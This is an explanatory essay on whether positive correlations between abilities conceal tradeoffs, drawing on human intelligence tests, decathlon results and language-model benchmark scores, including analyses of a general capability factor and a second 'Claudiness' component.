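A large first component does not show that one ability causes the scores. Krakauer lists other explanations. Each test may draw on many small mental processes, some of them shared with other tests. Abilities that start out separate may also help each other develop.

The correlations may be weaker among people who score high. Spearman noticed this when he compared typically developing children with children who had special educational needs. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* cites a study that split 10,535 Irish schoolchildren by verbal reasoning score into high and low scorers. The first component explained 36.2 per cent of the variance in seven other tests among the high scorers and 43.6 per cent among the low scorers. By the formula, these shares imply average correlations of about 0.26 and 0.34.

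Researchers disagree about how solid this finding is. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, describe the support for it as relatively consistent. But *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* (SLODR stands for "Spearman's law of diminishing returns") reports that only a little more than half of the studies in one meta-analysis directly confirmed it, and that the effect does not seem strong. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first component was larger in the low-scoring group at every age, but the difference was mostly not significant.

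The pattern might also come from the testing. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) reproduced it in a simulation by assuming that low motivation, illness or confusion about the language disturbs some people's scores more than others'. A child who is ill does badly on every test, so scores on different tests are correlated in a group with many such children.

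Even if abilities correlate less among high scorers, the correlations are still positive. As in van Noordwijk and de Jong's model, positive correlations across people do not rule out a tradeoff within each person.

Bardach and colleagues analysed the test scores of 17,979 American children in mathematics, reading, science, memory and mental flexibility between kindergarten and fifth grade. The role of the general factor stayed about the same as the children grew older, while the part of the scores specific to each subject mostly increased. Bardach and colleagues attribute this to children putting effort into particular subjects. That would fit the idea that children divide limited practice time among subjects, but the study did not measure how they spent their time.

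### Decathletes

Athletics offers a clearer test because physiology predicts a specific tradeoff. Some muscle fibres contract fast but tire quickly, and others are slower but resist fatigue, so a body built for sprinting should do worse over long distances. Decathletes compete in sprints and longer races, along with jumps, hurdles and throws, and every result is in seconds or metres.

Raoul Van Damme and colleagues analysed the results of 600 world-class decathletes in a 2002 Nature paper. Performances in every pair of events were positively correlated, including the 100 metres and the 1,500 metres. The researchers suspected that differences in overall ability were hiding the tradeoffs, since some athletes are better than others at everything.

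Van Damme and colleagues tried to remove the effect of general ability in two ways. First, they kept only the 133 athletes who had scored more than 8,000 points. Among these, speed over 100 metres and speed over 1,500 metres had a correlation of −0.21. Second, for the full group, they calculated a partial correlation for each pair of events, which adjusts for the athlete's results in the other eight. Two of the 45 pairs became significantly negative: the 1,500 metres with the 100 metres, and the 1,500 metres with the shot put. Thirteen pairs were still positive, and 30 showed no significant relationship. After adjustment for general ability, athletes who excelled most in a single event also tended to have worse averages across all ten (a correlation of −0.37). Van Damme and colleagues noted that training could explain some of this if athletes concentrated on certain events, in which case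 the tradeoff would come partly from limited time and not only from the body.

Walker and Caddigan (2015), in *Performance trade offs and individual quality*, repeated the exercise with the personal bests of 611 American college decathletes and criticized the earlier methods. Keeping only the top performers produces negative correlations between events even when there is no tradeoff. If two athletes have similar totals, the one who scores more in sprinting must score less in something else. Critics of the research on early specialization raised a similar problem about studying only elite adults. Walker and Caddigan also tested partial correlations on simulated athletes with known correlations. The estimates were 0.10 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the sign of the estimate for any one pair of events is unreliable.

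They instead used an older method that estimates how much overall quality contributes to each correlation and subtracts that amount. After a correction for bias, its errors in the simulation averaged almost zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| | Van Damme and colleagues | Walker and Caddigan |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes | 600, world class | 611, American colleges |
| Correlations before adjustment | all 45 positive | all 45 positive, from 0.2 to 0.84 |
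| 100 metres and 1,500 metres after adjustment | significantly negative | −0.07 |
| Most other pairs after adjustment | no significant relationship | between −0.1 and 0.1 |

The errors in the simulation are large enough that −0.07 is hard to tell from zero. If it were accurate, a typical decathlete who became 42.7 seconds faster over 1,500 metres, enough to move from the middle of the field into the top 2.5 per cent, would run the 100 metres only 0.064 seconds slower. The largest tradeoffs, of −0.12 to −0.14, were between the 400 metres and the throws.

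Walker and Caddigan also show how differences in quality between athletes can outweigh a real tradeoff. Suppose one standard deviation more of some muscle trait raises performance in one event by 0.4 standard deviations and lowers it in another by the same amount. The trait contributes 0.4 × −0.4 = −0.16 to the correlation between the two events. If differences in training and health contribute +0.49, the measured correlation is +0.33. An athlete who changed only the muscle trait would still get better at one event and worse at the other.

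Adjusting for quality reveals hidden tradeoffs only if quality consists of things like training, diet and illness. Some people's muscles may respond better to every kind of training, which would make them good at both sprinting and endurance running. In that case the positive correlation reflects how bodies work, and subtracting it would be misleading. We can't tell from the scores which kind of quality is involved, so Walker and Caddigan warn against citing their small negative correlations as evidence of tradeoffs. A proper test would require raising individuals under identical conditions, which is possible only with laboratory animals.

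*Performance trade-offs and ageing in the ‘world's greatest athletes’*, a later study, followed 1,369 elite athletes through several competitions, covering 6,418 decathlons and heptathlons and controlling for age, experience and wind. It reports strong tradeoffs between throwing, jumping and running, and another between throwing and running that emerged with age. Repeated results from the same person are better evidence than one set of personal bests, although athletes may also change their training as they age. The decathlon therefore gives some support for physical tradeoffs, but their size depends heavily on how the results are adjusted.

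### One factor in AI models

Language models' scores on different benchmarks are also correlated, more strongly than people's scores on different tests are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the results of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark was strongly related to it.

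Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers more benchmarks. The first component captured about half the variance, and its largest weights were all positive. A second, much weaker component was only borderline significant when compared with components from random data. Its weights were positive for agentic tasks, which take many steps, such as operating a computer or playing the factory-building game Factorio. They were negative for vision tests and the hardest level of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

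The second component is constructed to be unrelated to the first, so if all the weights in the first are positive, the second must have both positive and negative weights, whatever the data. The opposite signs therefore do not show that becoming better at agentic tasks makes a model worse at mathematics. Walker and Caddigan warn against reading such signs as tradeoffs in athletes, and the warning also applies to models. High Claudiness means that a model is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than expected from its general level.

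Epoch AI also publishes correlations between model rankings on pairs of benchmarks. The median correlation is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The page's description of its method swaps the last two figures and gives the number of benchmarks as 15, while the summary gives 17. The order used here fits the page's conclusion that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.

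### How release dates and budgets raise the correlations

A model from 2025 is usually better at everything than one from 2019, because its developers had more computation and better methods. Any two benchmarks will therefore tend to rank the two models in the same order, even if the benchmarks test largely unrelated skills. The invented scores below show how strong this effect can be.

| Released | Model | Coding | Mathematics |
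|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A | 20 | 40 |
| 2023 | B | 40 | 20 |
| 2024 | C | 50 | 70 |
| 2024 | D | 70 | 50 |
| 2025 | E | 80 | 100 |
| 2025 | F | 100 | 80 |

In each year, the model that is better at coding scores 20 points lower in mathematics than the other model. Across all six models, though, the correlation between coding and mathematics scores is +0.71, because both scores rise by 30 points a year.

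Epoch AI's own data have this problem. One of its benchmarks includes models from 2019 to 2025, while another covers only models released since December 2024. Scores on the first will tend to correlate with scores on other benchmarks that span many years, while the second may rank models of similar age and ability differently than those benchmarks do.

Krakauer measured part of the effect in 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. Release date alone explained 47 to 72 per cent of the variance, depending on the benchmark. Removing the trend over time reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 per cent. All ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, so release date can't be the whole explanation.

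The models still differ in resources after the trend is removed. Developers often release a large model and a much smaller, cheaper one at about the same time, and the large one usually does better on most tests. Some of the remaining 77 per cent probably reflects these differences in size and training computation. Comparing models of similar size and training computation could reveal tradeoffs that are not visible in these data, but none of these analyses does this.

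### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer also argues that the general factor grew stronger until early 2024 and has since weakened, as developers began building models that reason at length, use tools or specialize in code. The table shows the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

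| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The samples are too small to establish a decline. Krakauer compared the components with those from scores shuffled at random among the models. For the seven models of mid-2024, one shuffle in twenty produced a first component with a share of about 64 per cent or more. The last period has only four models, which is too few for the shuffling test, and a share of 64 per cent there could easily be chance. No second factor passed the test in any period or combination of benchmarks that Krakauer could check. Krakauer calls the evidence for a second factor suggestive and says more data is needed.

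The fall from 92 to 80 per cent is based on eight models in the first period and seven in the second. Krakauer attributes it to developers taking different approaches, but rising scores could also explain it. On a similar set of five benchmarks, average scores rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods, which left less room for models to differ in overall level. When models have similar overall levels, the first component explains less of the variation between them, even if they are no more specialized than before.

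A more basic problem with Krakauer's evidence for tradeoffs is that the method produces negative correlations even when there is no tradeoff. After subtracting the general factor from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and concluded that improvement "on one dimension comes at the expense of another". But subtracting the factor is close to subtracting each model's own average, and a model that is above its average on some tests must be below it on others. When K benchmarks have equal weights and equal leftover variance, the average leftover correlation is always −1/(K − 1). For five benchmarks that is −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer observed. Walker and Caddigan criticize the same method in research on athletes because it makes correlations look far more negative than they are.

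Some models may be relatively better at hard reasoning and others at routine work. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated (+0.59), as did school arithmetic and programming (+0.53), while school arithmetic and graduate-level science were negatively correlated (−0.80). These differences are relative, so a model could improve at both kinds of work and still show them.

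### One deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI's analysis suggests two explanations for why one component captures so much of the variance. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many separate abilities that must each be improved separately, but the scores rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on all of them. This resembles the older debate about whether g is a real capacity or a by-product of many processes.

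Both explanations predict high correlations between benchmarks, but they differ on what happens when a developer's budget is fixed. If there is one deep ability, the developer has no tradeoff to make. If abilities are separate, the developer has to choose which to improve, and all of them can improve at once only if the budget grows. That would be a time-budget tradeoff like the one that limits people's careers, and the industry's rising spending would have hidden it so far.

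The history of AI supports each explanation in part. AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players but could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict text, but they soon beat specialized programs at many language tasks. Claudiness is some evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. The analysis describes this evidence as weak, and developers' heavy spending on specialized training data as potentially stronger evidence.

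SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that developers buy training environments, which are simulated copies of software such as Slack, Salesforce, Gmail and Atlassian in which a model can practise. These purchases alone don't show how much skill transfers between programs. Developers may buy several environments because skill at one program doesn't fully carry over to the others, or because variety helps a model learn general skills. They buy each environment once and reuse it for later models, so even if every ability needs its own investment, they don't have to repeat all of that spending for each new model.

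The Epoch AI analysis suggests that a better way to tell the explanations apart would be to give models an unusual test that their developers had not trained them for, and see whether the scores follow the general component. Haznitrama and colleagues come close to this with three tests adapted from neuropsychology. Models had to find the missing piece of a pattern, search boxes for tokens without repeating a search, and notice when a sorting rule had changed. Across ten models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, which favours the deep explanation. But scores on the picture version of the pattern test had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average.

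Ten models are too few to settle the matter. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.86 is compatible with a true one from about 0.5 to 0.97, and a measured 0.09 with a true one from about −0.6 to 0.7. Haznitrama and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning in two of the models for the pattern test because those models were using up their output limits, and this may have changed their ranking. People outside the companies also can't be sure that the models were never trained on such puzzles.

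### Uneven profiles and tradeoffs

Models are often very good at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder, but the strengths don't necessarily cause the weaknesses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well the company's coding agents do its own research work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents finish an estimated 79 per cent of tasks without human help when monitoring training runs, and 25 per cent when writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, presents the two figures as a strength and a weakness, but they give no evidence that learning to monitor training runs made the agents worse at writing serving code.

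The tasks may differ in difficulty. Someone who spells 79 per cent of words correctly and solves 25 per cent of chess problems has not lost chess ability by learning to spell. Serving code may also need knowledge of a company's systems that an agent lacks, or there may be less training material for it. In the seven months before the report, from March to October, the agents' average success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. These averages don't show whether the agents got worse at any one kind of task.

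As with GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and programming, finding a tradeoff would require comparing versions of one model that had the same total training, divided differently between the tasks. Suppose a version trained more on monitoring scored 85 per cent on monitoring and 20 on serving code, and a version trained more on serving code scored 75 and 35. Those scores would show a tradeoff. If a larger model with a larger training budget then scored 90 on monitoring and 50 on serving code, the tradeoff would still exist at a given size, but it would not have stopped the developer from improving both.

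Another way is to compare one model before and after further training, as Harmon and colleagues did. They found losses that benchmark correlations can't reveal. A model that loses a few points of general knowledge while learning to code can still rank above a smaller model on every benchmark, so the correlation between knowledge and coding would be positive despite the loss.

Haznitrama and colleagues report a weakness that probably does not result from a strength. On the box-searching test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw only pictures and 0.99 when it also got a text description containing the same information. It could evidently do the search but had trouble reading the state of the boxes from the picture. People's scores on this test did not differ significantly between pictures and text. On the pattern test, people did much better with pictures (81 per cent) than with symbols (about 44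 per cent), while the models generally did better with symbols. A model that learned to read pictures more reliably would have more even scores, and there is no evidence that it would lose any skill with text.
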